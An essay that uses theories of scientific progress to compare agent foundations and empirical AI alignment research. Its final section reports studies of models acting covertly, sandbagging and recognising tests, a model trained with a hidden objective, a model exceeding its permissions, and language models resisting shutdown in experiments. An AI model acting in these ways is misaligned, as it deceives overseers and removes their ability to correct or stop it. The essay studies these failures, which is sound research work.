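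On Bird's account, chemists lost no knowledge when they stopped believing that metals contain phlogiston, because the belief was false and so they had never known it. They still knew that metals shine and bend, and the explanation they gave up had never counted as progress on this account.

However, Bird also wants to credit false theories such as Thomson's. He looks for a weaker, true claim that follows from the false theory, and asks whether scientists knew it. Part of the loss could then count again. "Metals have something special in common that makes them alike" follows from phlogiston theory and is true. If phlogiston chemists knew it and their successors stopped believing it, knowledge was lost. It is doubtful that they knew it, because much of their reason for believing it was a mistaken theory about what the common thing was.

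If scientists only add to their knowledge, we don't need to count what they know to see progress, because the later body of knowledge contains the earlier one. We need to count when they give up something they knew, or when we compare how much two groups have learned. Islas objects that Bird never says how to assess the content of scientific knowledge, and suggests checking whether the later body of knowledge implies new, relevant and unexpected facts, and whether tests confirm some of them. But deciding which facts are relevant partly means judging how important they are.

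Bird's account also assumes that scientists can recognise some truths. He points to claims that nobody has ever refuted, such as that chemical substances consist of atoms, to answer the argument that our theories will probably turn out false because past ones did. Islas replies that Étienne François Geoffroy's 1718 table of chemical substances doesn't mention atoms, and that Lavoisier thought chemists knew nothing about them. This shows only that chemists once did without the claim. Nobody has refuted it, and Bird needs only some claims to survive.

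### Understanding and usefulness

Dellsén defines scientific progress as an increase in understanding, which happens when scientists grasp how to correctly explain or reliably predict more aspects of the world than before. They don't need to know that the explanation is correct, or even believe it. In 1905 Einstein explained Brownian motion, the jittering of small particles in a fluid, using a theory of heat that was still highly speculative. Dellsén counts this as progress even though there wasn't yet enough evidence to call it knowledge. But scientists might also know that births outside Berlin's hospitals rise and fall with the number of storks nearby. He doesn't count that knowledge as progress, because it doesn't help anyone understand births or storks.

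The phlogiston explanation of metals was incorrect, so dropping it was not a loss of understanding. One could disagree, because understanding comes in degrees and may depend on how close a theory is to the truth. For example, a chemist who looked for something that metals share was at least looking for the right kind of thing.

A false theory can make reliable predictions, as the classical theories of refraction did. By Laudan's count, physicists lost this success as soon as they adopted theories built on Bohr's atom. By Dellsén's definition, they would have lost it only if they forgot how to make the predictions, because they could still calculate with the classical theory after they stopped believing it. His later definition, in *The Noetic Approach*, depends on whether research enables "relevant members of society" to understand better. If these include students, a textbook that leaves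 out a useful old method could cause a loss even while older physicists remember it.

This makes Kuhn losses less common, but we still have to count. To say that scientists can explain more aspects of the world than before, we have to decide whether the fact that metals shine and the fact that they bend are one aspect or two. If scientists have gained some explanations and lost others, we also have to decide which matter more.

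An explanation that was never itself progress may still have helped to bring progress about. Rowbottom (2010), in *What scientific progress is not*, argues against Bird that false beliefs may promote progress. Bird could agree, since something can lead to knowledge without being knowledge. But then scientists who give up a false explanation may also lose the research it would have led to, a loss that none of these accounts includes at the time.

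Like Kuhn and Laudan, Shan defines progress by what science does with problems, but he makes this kind of usefulness central by asking how much science's ways of defining and solving problems help further research. He therefore allows that defining a problem well can be part of progress, whereas Laudan counts a new problem towards progress only once someone has solved it.

On this view, dropping a false explanation is a loss if it deprives scientists of a productive way of working. Phlogiston chemists said that heating an ore with charcoal produces metal because the charcoal gives its phlogiston to the ore. Lavoisier's followers explained the process differently but could still carry it out, so they lost little. The phlogiston explanation of why metals are alike is harder to judge. Giving it up may have been a serious loss if it led chemists to experiments and problems they would otherwise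 have missed, but not if it only gave them a satisfying answer.

Historians could investigate which it was, but we still might not know which theory was more useful overall. One way of working may be better for studying the qualities of substances and another for studying their weights, so choosing between them again depends on how much each kind of problem matters.

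## When to draw up the count: recovered losses and rates of progress

A later theory can recover a lost solution, so the result of a count can depend on its date, even when people agree on the problems and their weights. In the twentieth century, chemists found a new explanation of why metals are alike, more than a hundred years after Lavoisier's followers gave up the old one. Midwinter and Janssen describe a loss in physics that lasted only a few years, so we can compare the count before and after the recovery.

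### A constant lost and recovered

One end of a hydrogen chloride molecule carries a slight positive charge and the other a slight negative one. An electric field tends to turn such molecules into line with it, while heat knocks them out of line again. The susceptibility of a gas measures how strongly it responds to the field. The part that comes from molecules turning is

$$\chi = \frac{NC\mu^2}{kT},$$

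where $N$ is the number of molecules, $\mu$ is the electric moment of each one (a measure of how far its charges are separated), $T$ is the temperature, $k$ is Boltzmann's constant and $C$ is a pure number.

In classical physics, $C$ is 1/3. If no direction is special before the field is switched on, the average square of the molecules' moments divides equally among the three dimensions of space, so a third of it lies along the field. This result hardly depends on what one assumes about the molecules.

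The "old quantum theory", which physicists built on Bohr's model of the atom, kept much of classical mechanics but allowed only certain motions. It had great success with spectra, the patterns of wavelengths that substances emit and absorb. But when Wolfgang Pauli used it in 1921 to calculate the susceptibility of gases like hydrogen chloride, he got a much larger $C$. Linus Pauling repeated the calculation in early 1926, after new experiments suggested that rotation comes in half-integer multiples of the basic unit, not whole ones. His value was larger still. The American physicist John Van Vleck liked to list the successive values:

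| Theory | Value of $C$ | Multiple of the classical value |
|---|---|---|
| Classical theory, 1912 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Old quantum theory, whole units (Pauli) | 1.54 | 4.6 |
| Old quantum theory, half units (Pauling) | 4.57 | 13.7 |
| Quantum mechanics, 1926 | 1/3 | 1 |

The old quantum theory's rules about rotation caused the trouble. In classical theory, molecules with enough energy to turn in full circles contribute nothing on average, and the whole response comes from slower ones that swing back and forth. The old quantum theory ruled out the state without rotation. It also allowed the axis of rotation only certain angles to the field, and Pauli and Pauling applied this rule even to molecules not yet in a field.

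Let $l$ be the amount of rotation and $m$ the part of it that is about the direction of the field. For a given $l$, a rotating molecule's response is proportional to $3m^2/l^2 - 1$. If the axes point at random, $m^2/l^2$ averages 1/3 and the response vanishes. Under Pauling's rules, the average is

$$\frac{l+1}{3l},$$

which is 1 for the slowest rotation ($l = 1/2$) and 5/9 for the next. The rotating molecules therefore supplied the whole response, and far too much of it. In quantum mechanics, the square of the total rotation is $l(l+1)$ instead of $l^2$, so the average is exactly 1/3 for every rotating state. The response comes entirely from molecules in the state without rotation, which the new theory allows.

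Van Vleck found this in 1926, but *Nature* asked him to shorten his note, and three other papers with the same result reached print first. All four treated the molecule as a rigid rotating dumbbell. Van Vleck then proved that quantum mechanics gives 1/3 for a broad class of models. (He later supervised Kuhn's doctorate in physics, though Kuhn seems never to have used the case as an example of a loss.)

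### How the date changes the verdict

In the 1910s, the old quantum theory had also lost the classical explanation of where refraction behaves unusually. The evidence there had favoured the classical result all along, but nobody had comparable evidence about $C$. Pauli merely remarked that his value differed from the classical one and urged experimenters to test it. Infrared spectra give the distance between a molecule's two nuclei, and he thought this would set an upper limit on the molecule's electric moment. C. T. Zahn tried the test in 1924, but the limit was 6 times the classical prediction and 13 times Pauli's, so it ruled out neither. Reliable data in favour of 1/3 seem to have arrived only after quantum mechanics had restored that value.

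Laudan counts only observed states of affairs as solved problems, so in 1921 the classical theory had no solution here for the old quantum theory to lose. At most, the old quantum theory had a conceptual problem, because physicists expected quantum results to approach classical ones at high temperatures, but Pauling's $C$ rose from about 1.6 at low temperatures to 4.57 at high ones. By about 1930, the same discrepancy was a failure to explain a known fact.

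Suppose the old quantum theory's gains in explaining spectra weigh 4, and the losses over refraction and susceptibility weigh 3 each. These weights are invented, and the table leaves out conceptual problems and the doubling in Laudan's formula. The old quantum theory's lead over classical theory is then:

| Date of the count | Losses that count | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1922 | Refraction | 1 |
| 1925, after Kramers repaired the fault over refraction | None | 4 |
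| 1930, counting Kramers's repair as part of the old quantum theory | Susceptibility | 1 |
| 1930, counting it as part of a later theory | Refraction and susceptibility | −2 |

The last two rows differ because it is unclear which theory should get the credit for the repair. Kramers worked out his formula within the old quantum theory, but he, Bohr and John Slater soon built it into a new theory that abandoned several of the old theory's basic assumptions.

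Which date to use depends on the purpose of the count. If we want to know whether physicists in 1922 had good reason to prefer the old quantum theory, we should use the list of what they knew then. If we want to know whether the theory was in fact better at explaining the world, the list from 1930 is better because it contains facts nobody knew earlier. Either list can be fair as long as we apply it to both theories.

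Sometimes waiting makes the count unnecessary. Quantum mechanics explains spectra, refraction and susceptibility, so on these three problems it improves on classical theory without any loss. But this doesn't settle whether the old quantum theory was an advance on classical theory.

The old quantum theory also contributed to the recovery. Physicists had borrowed methods from astronomy for calculating how a small disturbance affects an orbit, and Kramers used them to derive his formula. His formula inspired Werner Heisenberg's first paper on quantum mechanics, and Van Vleck adapted the same methods to calculate susceptibilities. A count of solved problems in 1925 would have left out this use of the old theory.

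Textbooks can make the count harder by mentioning losses only after someone has recovered them. Van Vleck's 1926 book on the old quantum theory discusses the loss over refraction, which Kramers had just repaired, but never mentions the one over susceptibility, although Van Vleck had known of Pauli's result since his student days. His 1932 book has a whole chapter on the problems with susceptibility, by then solved, and leaves the impression that physicists had known of contrary evidence at the time. In the draft of a later edition, he cut that chapter to a section of four typewritten pages. Someone counting losses from the 1926 book would have found the refraction loss, which had already been repaired, but missed the outstanding loss over susceptibility.

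### Adequacy and rate of progress

Laudan used two measures, one for a research tradition's present state and one for how it is changing. As Moser explains them, a tradition's momentary adequacy is how effective its latest theories are at solving problems. Its rate of progress is how fast its adequacy changes over a given period. If $A(t)$ is its adequacy at time $t$, its rate between times $s$ and $t$ is

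$$\frac{A(t) - A(s)}{t - s}.$$

Laudan also defined a tradition's general progress, which is the difference in adequacy between its oldest theories and its newest.

Adequacy determines which theory scientists should accept, meaning treat as the best available. The rate of progress helps them decide what to pursue, meaning what is worth working on. According to Laudan, scientists can always reasonably pursue the tradition that is progressing fastest.

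Take an old tradition and a young one, and for the moment let adequacy be the number of solved problems:

| | Old tradition | Young tradition |
|---|---|---|
| Solved at the start | 2, a century ago | 0, ten years ago |
| Solved five years ago | 58 | 5 |
| Solved now | 60 | 20 |
| General progress | 58 | 20 |
| Rate over the last five years | 0.4 a year | 3 a year |

Scientists should accept the old tradition, which leads by 60 to 20, but they can reasonably work on the young one. If both rates continued, the young tradition would catch up in a little over fifteen years. Laudan's rule doesn't assume that the rates will continue, so a scientist can follow it without predicting that the young tradition will overtake the old one.

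The distinction allowed Laudan to say that the early Copernicans were right to work on the idea that the earth moves round the sun, but wrong to accept it. He thought it was more rational in the sixteenth century to accept Aristotle's, Ptolemy's or Tycho Brahe's account of the heavens. (In Tycho's system, the planets circle the sun, which itself circles the earth.) The historian Robert Westman objected that this rates the Jesuits who opposed Copernicus above his supporters. Laudan agreed that it probably does, but saw no reason to think a theory deserved acceptance from the start because it later proved better. His verdict that it was premature to accept Wegener's theory in the 1930s rests on the same distinction.

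This seems right about acceptance. If later success could justify earlier belief, a lucky guess would be as reasonable as a careful inference. Laudan's claim about pursuit needs more support. By his own rule, he must show that Copernicus's theory was progressing faster than its rivals to show that it was worth pursuing. In his reply to Westman, he gave no rate of progress for any of these theories.

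### Whether a high rate justifies pursuit

The rate depends on the period one chooses. Suppose that in the past five years the young tradition solved 15 problems, all more than three years ago, while the old one solved 2, both this year. Over five years the young tradition is faster, at 3 problems a year to 0.4, but over the last three years the old one is faster because the young one has solved nothing. Laudan's rule could therefore support choosing either. A new tradition's rate can also be high merely because its members started with the easiest problems.

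Counting anomalies as well as solved problems makes the rate of progress favour traditions that are catching up. Suppose every problem has a weight of 1. A tradition that solves a problem nobody had solved before raises its score by 1. If a rival had already solved the problem, the tradition gains a solution and also removes an anomaly, so its score rises by 2. Repeating a rival's success, or recovering a Kuhn loss while the theory that had the solution still counts as a rival, therefore raises a tradition's rate twice as much as explaining something new.

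One could avoid this by measuring how fast a tradition's lead over its rival grows. Each kind of success adds 2 to the lead, because solving a new problem also gives the rival an anomaly.

A tradition that has just begun has no rate of progress yet, because measuring one requires two dates. Laudan's rule still allows scientists to work on it, since he said only that a higher rate is enough to make pursuit rational. But the rule gives them no reason to be the first to try an idea, when they have the least other guidance.

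In *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality*, von Eckardt (1990) used cognitive science as her main case in criticising Laudan's rule. People were still arguing then about whether the field, which studies the mind as a system that processes information, was worth pursuing. Its rate of progress is hard to compare with that of behaviourism. Behaviourists had tried to explain how rewards and punishments shape what people do, whereas cognitive scientists also asked what goes on in the mind when someone understands a sentence. To say which tradition was progressing faster, one would first have to decide whether success with one kind of problem is worth as much as success with the other.

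Moser objects that a tradition can improve its score with ad hoc changes, which are makeshift hypotheses that each deal with one awkward fact. Since Laudan counts a problem as solved once a theory entails the puzzling fact, a scientist could add such a hypothesis every month and achieve a high rate of progress. Laudan might reply that a theory with many such hypotheses conflicts with the scientific preference for simplicity, which would count as a conceptual problem. This reply works only if the conceptual problem weighs at least as much as the facts the hypotheses explain.

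Moser also thinks Laudan's account is inconsistent because of the circle he found in it, where rationality is based on progress and progress on standards of rationality. Laudan could give up one half of the circle, but according to Moser he would then lose either his main innovation or his notion of an adequate solution.

A defender could say that Laudan used "rational" in two senses. On this reading, scientists start with standards for what counts as solving a problem and measure progress by them. It is then rational to choose the theory that has made the most progress. This avoids the inconsistency, but rational choice no longer rests on progress alone.

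Changing standards also make the rate of progress harder to measure in practice. Suppose that over the past ten years a tradition's adequacy rose from 50 to 55 by the standards of ten years ago, and from 30 to 40 by today's stricter ones. The tradition improved by both sets of standards, but if we judge each date by the standards of its time, adequacy falls from 50 to 40. To get a meaningful rate, we need to apply the same standards to both dates.

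Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, base their account of pursuit on what scientists can expect to learn. Following Charles Sanders Peirce, they compare choosing what to investigate to choosing an investment. Scientists should estimate how valuable the possible results are and how likely they are to get them, and weigh this against the cost. Other things being equal, a project is more worth pursuing if its expected gain is larger or its cost is lower.

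If projects differ in both expected gain and cost, the choice is harder. Suppose one project has an expected gain of 5 and a cost of 1, and another has an expected gain of 10 and a cost of 4, in the same units. The first has the higher gain per unit of cost, but the second has the larger net gain. Duerr and Fischer don't offer a formula for such cases. They want competent scientists to judge how far a theory is likely to have virtues such as explanatory power and coherence, and to weigh those virtues consistently with their judgements about other cases.

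On this account, a project can be worth pursuing without any record of success. Before physicists discovered the Higgs boson in 2012, they expected experiments at the Large Hadron Collider to be highly informative whether or not the particle turned up. A rate of past progress would not have reflected this reason for doing them. Duerr and Fischer also think that simplicity or unifying power can justify working on an idea without being enough to justify accepting it.

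Expected gains are harder to check than past ones. Supporters of a tradition usually expect it to do well, but outsiders can at least examine its record of solved problems. It seems best to treat the rate of progress as evidence about future gains, and to give it less weight when conditions are changing or the record is short.

### Allowing for effort

Laudan's rate measures progress per year, regardless of how many people do the work. Suppose a tradition with 1,000 researchers solves 30 problems a year and another with 20 researchers solves 3. The first progresses ten times as fast, but the second solves five times as many problems per researcher (0.15 a year, compared with 0.03).

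The effort spent on a theory shouldn't affect whether we accept it. A theory that explains the orbit of Mars explains it equally well whether one astronomer worked on it or a thousand did. Effort also shouldn't affect our estimate of how much a tradition has added to science, because a success isn't smaller if it took a lot of work.

Effort matters in deciding which theory to pursue, but dividing progress by the number of researchers can be misleading. Several physicists separately calculated the same susceptibility in 1926, and this measure would have counted that against quantum mechanics, although their agreement was hardly a defect of the theory. More generally, we can't infer from the average researcher's output how much another researcher would add.

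Suppose each tradition's output grows with the square root of its size, so that four times as many researchers solve only twice as many problems. The large tradition would then solve about 4.2 problems a year with 20 researchers, compared with the small one's 3, and the small tradition would solve about 21 with 1,000 researchers, compared with the large one's 30. The large tradition is therefore more productive at any equal size, even though its researchers solve fewer problems each at the traditions' current sizes. But a new researcher would add about 0.075 problems a year to the small tradition and only 0.015 to the large one, so someone deciding where to work has a reason to choose the small one.

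The square root is only an assumption, and a tradition that needs large instruments might become more productive per person as it grows. In practice we rarely know how output depends on size. Another drawback of Laudan's unadjusted rate is that following his rule can change it. If scientists join the tradition with the highest rate, it will probably solve more problems because it has more people, and its higher rate will then attract still more. A small early lead could grow this way even if the other tradition would have done better with the same support.

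When a tradition has failed to solve a problem, we should also consider how hard its members tried. Most physicists working on the old quantum theory concentrated on spectra, and few paid attention to susceptibility. If nobody had tried to calculate $C$, the lack of a correct value would have been little evidence against the theory. But Pauli and later Pauling did try, and Pauling's value was further from 1/3 than Pauli's, even though he used what seemed to be a better rule for rotation. This suggests that the fault lay in the theory and that more work along the same lines would not have fixed it.

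## What agent foundations and empirical alignment research set out to solve, and what they solved

The scientific disputes discussed so far ended long ago, but a similar one continues between two kinds of research in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems behave as people intend. Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical work on what ideal or highly capable agents are and how to make them safe, largely independent of any particular AI system. Empirical alignment researchers train, test and inspect existing AI models, now mostly language models. To judge which kind of research has solved more problems, we first need a list of what each was trying to solve.

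The two lists overlap, partly because the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, worked on both. MIRI wrote its research agenda in 2014. It added "agent foundations" to the title in 2016 to distinguish the agenda from a new one, according to an update to its *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). MIRI announced the new agenda, on machine learning, in *New paper* (2016) and gave it about half of its researchers' time.

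### The problems of agent foundations

The research agenda *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) sets out three questions about AI systems much more intelligent than people. How can we make such a system pursue its goals reliably? How can we specify goals that are good for people? And since programmers will make mistakes, how can we make sure the system helps correct them?

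They didn't think testing could settle these questions, because a capable system may find strategies that no test allows for. Their example is a program that evolved circuit designs by trial and selection to produce an oscillator. One of its designs used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio to pick up signals from nearby computers. A simulation that included only the features that seemed relevant would not have shown this.

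They therefore wanted a precise statement of the task and an explanation of why a practical system should succeed at it. They compared this to computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the whole tree of possible moves. Nobody can run that search, but it defines what a practical chess program approximates. A solution in agent foundations is likewise usually a definition or a proof, and it need not be runnable.

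One problem was logical uncertainty. Someone may know exactly which program a computer is running without knowing what it will output, because working out the answer takes too long. Standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows all the consequences of what it believes, so it cannot represent this kind of uncertainty.

Another problem was how to identify what a model's concepts refer to, which Soares and Fallenstein called ontology identification. Suppose we want a machine to make diamonds, and we define diamond as a certain arrangement of atoms. If the machine comes to model the world with quantum physics, its model may contain nothing that obviously corresponds to the atoms in our definition. We would still need a way for it to identify diamonds.

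A third problem was how a machine could trust a smarter successor it designed. It can't check everything the successor would do, since a machine that could would already be as smart. It might instead reason that the successor thinks as it does, and that its own thinking is sound. But Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that a consistent formal system of sufficient strength can't prove its own consistency, so a machine that relies on formal proof can't justify the claim that its own thinking is sound.

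In decision theory, the difficulty is to say what would happen if an agent did something that it won't do. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, illustrate it with an agent that can take either \$5 or \$10 and wants as much money as possible. The agent knows its own program, which searches for proofs about what each choice would bring. If it finds a proof that taking the \$5 brings more, it takes the \$5, and otherwise it takes the \$10. Surprisingly, it takes the \$5 if it searches for long enough:

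1. Let $P$ be the statement "If I take the \$5 I get \$5, and if I take the \$10 I get \$0."
2. Suppose there is a proof of $P$. The agent finds it and takes the \$5.
3. $P$ is then true. The agent does get \$5, and since it doesn't take the \$10, logic counts anything that begins "if I take the \$10" as true.
4. The agent can follow this reasoning, so it can prove that if $P$ is provable, $P$ is true.
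5. By Löb's theorem, whenever one can prove this about a statement, one can prove the statement itself. There is therefore a proof of $P$, and the agent finds it.

Nothing in the proof is wrong. The trouble lies in using ordinary "if" statements to compare actions, and nobody has found a satisfactory replacement.

Demski and Garrabrant say all these problems arise because a real agent is part of the world it acts on. Most theories treat an agent like someone playing a video game, who is outside the game and can hold all of it in mind. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, considers every environment that a computer could simulate, but no computer could run AIXI itself, so none of those environments can contain it. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, set out to prove that AIXI fails in the ways people commonly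 say it does.

Demski and Garrabrant add a problem they call subsystem alignment, which has no heading in the 2014 agenda. It is the task of preventing an agent that searches for a good plan or program from producing something that pursues a goal of its own that no one intended.

The number of problems in agent foundations depends on how they are divided. The 2014 agenda had six supporting papers, but its text labels 14 "technical problems" and one philosophical one. Demski and Garrabrant divide the subject into four problems but insist that these are aspects of a single problem. Solving one of the 15 could therefore count as solving a fifteenth of the programme's problems or part of its only problem.

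### What logical induction proved

The best-known result concerns logical uncertainty. By the laws of probability, if $A$ implies $B$, $B$ must be at least as probable as $A$. Every true statement of arithmetic follows, in the relevant sense, from "1 + 1 = 2", so a perfect reasoner must be as sure of each one as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. It can't doubt whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) replaced this standard with one that a limited reasoner can meet. It treats the reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays \$1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 60 cents means a probability of 60%. A slow process proves theorems one by one, while traders buy and sell at the current prices. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader whose strategy runs in polynomial time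 (roughly, efficiently) can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

If the reasoner gives 60% probability to each of two statements that can't both be true, a trader can sell one share of each for \$1.20 in total and pay out at most \$1, for a guaranteed profit of at least 20 cents. If the reasoner made this mistake forever, on pairs that an efficient program could pick out, the trader's profits would grow without limit. A logical inductor must therefore learn to avoid the mistake, and it can do so before anyone has proved or refuted either statement.

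Garrabrant and colleagues gave an algorithm that meets the criterion and proved that many other desirable properties follow from it. A logical inductor learns to assign a probability of about 10% to the claim that a distant digit of π is a 7, provided there is no efficient way to predict the digits. Its beliefs become consistent in the limit, and it learns to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones without the usual paradoxes of self-reference.

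The proofs give little indication of how soon any of this happens. The algorithm uses its resources inefficiently and doesn't select what to reason about. Garrabrant and colleagues called it a "partial solution" and "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They also said it wasn't clear what a full solution would be, so they worked from a list of properties a good reasoner should have.

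Outsiders have rated logical induction more highly than Garrabrant has. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) calls it the "crown jewel" of the literature on logical uncertainty. Three years after the proof, Garrabrant and Demski still listed logical uncertainty among the major open problems and called logical induction an early attempt. It seems fair to count the problem as partly solved.

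Theorists have solved some narrower problems. Soares and Fallenstein report a 2014 proof that programs which can read one another's code can cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma without letting others exploit them. Another problem arises when players learn to predict each other, because if each simulates the other, the simulations never end. Demski and Garrabrant describe "reflective oracles", imaginary devices that answer questions about what the simulating programs will do, and answer randomly wherever a definite answer would lead to a contradiction. These oracles solve the problem very generally, but the solution requires players with unlimited computing power.

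### Training and inspecting existing models

Empirical researchers took over the question of how to give a machine goals that nobody can write down. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), which lists MIRI's agendas among the work it builds on, asks how to create agents that "behave in accordance with the user's intentions". It proposes having people judge a system's behaviour, training a second model to predict their judgements, and rewarding the system according to those predictions.

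Training from human feedback had already worked on a small scale in 2017, when researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip from about 900 human comparisons between pairs of short clips. In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a language model trained this way to those of GPT-3, a model more than 100 times as large. The method then became a standard way to make chatbots. It requires people who can recognise a good backflip or a good answer, but they don't have to define one.

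They may not recognise deception. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained OpenAI's models o3 and o4-mini to reason about written rules against deception before acting, then looked for covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test, in 26 evaluations unlike the training tasks. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

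These rates come from situations designed to tempt the models, so they don't measure how often the models would act covertly in ordinary use. A bigger problem is that the models often recognised they were being tested. Covert actions became less common when the researchers increased this awareness and more common when they reduced it. The researchers could not rule out that some of the improvement came from models noticing the test.

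Inspecting a model's internals might help, because it doesn't rely only on the model's behavior. Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes training a language model with the concealed goal of exploiting known flaws in the models that score answers during training. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its goal. The three with access to its internals and training data found the goal, and the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not.

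One of the methods was to break the model's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. This is a practical method related to ontology identification, since it looks for where a machine's model of the world represents a human concept. The teams also searched the training data, so their success can't be attributed entirely to interpretability, the study of how models work internally. People had also planted the goal, so they knew there was something to find.

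AI systems may now take over some of the work of fixing such failures. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues published *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Soares and Fallenstein had chosen their problems partly because they thought delegating them to machines was unsafe. The two positions are compatible if people can check each repair without trusting the system that made it.

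If models behave better because they recognise tests, good test results are weaker evidence of how they will behave elsewhere. Laudan wouldn't call this an anomaly until a rival had solved it. It is closer to a conceptual problem, because it casts doubt on how empirical researchers show they have solved their other problems.

Models also still fail tests openly. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due for public release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions. The tests found this fault before release, but training had not removed it.

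### Corrigibility as a mathematical problem

Both programmes have worked on corrigibility, the problem of building an agent that lets people correct it. Its history shows how a problem can change as it passes from one programme to the other. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) sets out four requirements for a corrigible agent. The agent should tolerate, and preferably assist, attempts to change it or turn it off. It should not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should repair broken safety measures, or at least report them. Any new agents it builds should also be corrigible.

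They studied a small version of this, in which the programmers have a button that tells the agent to shut down. They wanted a utility function, a rule that scores outcomes, with these effects on an agent that maximises its expected score:

1. It shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to cause a press.
4. It builds other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands.
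5. Otherwise it pursues its normal goal.

The obvious approach is to score the normal goal if nobody presses the button, and to give a fixed reward $c$ for shutting down if someone does. If the normal goal is worth $v$ and the probability of a press is $p$, the agent expects

$$(1-p)v + pc.$$

Suppose $v$ is 10 and $p$ is 50%. By interfering, the agent can change $p$ to 10% or 90%, but the effort lowers $v$ to 9. Its expected scores are:

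| Reward $c$ for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Make a press less likely | Make a press more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | **8.3** | 2.7 |
| 10 | **10** | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 30 | 20 | 11.1 | **27.9** |

The agent resists shutdown if the reward is too low and tries to cause shutdown if the reward is too high, perhaps by doing something alarming. A reward of 10 works here, but it would stop working if the agent's prospects changed.

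Stuart Armstrong's technique of utility indifference adjusts the reward automatically. Let $U_N$ be the score for the normal goal and $U_S$ the score for shutting down properly. If someone presses the button after the agent has taken action $a$, the agent receives $U_S$ plus a correction

$$f(a) = E[U_N \mid \text{no press}; a] - E[U_S \mid \text{press}; a].$$

The agent now expects the same score whether or not anyone presses the button, so it won't give up any score to change the probability of a press. It still shuts down when someone presses the button. But Soares and colleagues showed that before a press it acts exactly as if it believed nobody would ever press the button, which causes two failures.

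One problem concerns the agents that an agent builds. Suppose an agent is writing software to control heavy machinery. Making the machinery obey shutdown commands would take a little effort, and the agent would gain nothing from it, because the correction makes up for whatever the agent would lose in a shutdown.

The other involves luck. Suppose the agent will score 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it just watches, it expects 5. It could instead build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only on heads, making the expected score given no press 10, so the agent has an incentive to build the arm and shut itself down after bad news.

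Soares and colleagues concluded that nobody had a solution. They thought better reasoning about "what would happen if" might deal with the coin, which would make corrigibility depend partly on the \$5 and \$10 problem. The problem with the machinery looked harder, because an agent that behaves exactly like one pursuing its normal goal won't try to keep other machines under control. They suggested that a solution might have to abandon utility maximisation.

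Later theorists mostly narrowed the problem or made the obstacle more general. Thornley (2024), in *The Shutdown Problem*, kept the requirements about the button and the agent's competence but left out repairing the button and controlling new agents. He proved three theorems that don't assume a utility function. Roughly, under conditions that look harmless:

- An agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent a press, and one that prefers a press will try to cause it.
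- An agent that discriminates between outcomes well enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences.
- The more patient an agent is, the more it will pay now to influence the button later.

To be sure that an agent will leave the button alone, we must therefore make it violate at least one of the conditions. When Thornley first looked at the conditions, he found none that would clearly be both feasible and helpful to violate.

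One candidate is the assumption that an agent can compare any two outcomes. If an agent is indifferent between shutting down and carrying on, a slight improvement in its work makes it prefer to carry on. If it doesn't rank the two options at all, even as equal, it has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and a slight improvement need not create a preference. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also uses such gaps in its solution. It models shutdown as a game in which the machine can block or cause its own shutdown, and requires the machine's preferences about shutdown to be independent of its other preferences.

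Two other proposals each change a different part of the problem. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) argues that no single reward can satisfy all five of the 2015 requirements in every environment of a broad class, so it gives the agent several separate utilities. In *Shutdown seeking AI*, Goldstein (2024) accepts an agent that wants people to shut it down, and argues that it need not manipulate them into doing so.

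Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, doubts that the theorems support all the conclusions people have drawn from them. An agent may have many goals, some of which, such as respect for human wishes, could outweigh staying in operation. An argument about existential risk depends on whether agents would resist shutdown when their actions were about to cause a catastrophe, and a catastrophe would also set back most goals an agent might have. Thorstad also drops the requirement that an agent never cause its own shutdown, since an agent about to do great harm perhaps should shut itself down.

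### Shutdown tests on language models

Experimenters tested language models instead of the agent in the theorems, and used a message instead of a button. Thorstad describes a study in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems. Partway through, the models learned that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

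An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced resistance to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the researchers added that shutdown took priority over every other instruction, Grok 4 still resisted 2% of the time. A team at Google DeepMind then told three models how to comply, by continuing to ask for the next problem, and the resistance disappeared. Thorstad concludes that much of the resistance came from unclear instructions. This is plausible, but it also means that whether a model allows shutdown can depend on small details of wording.

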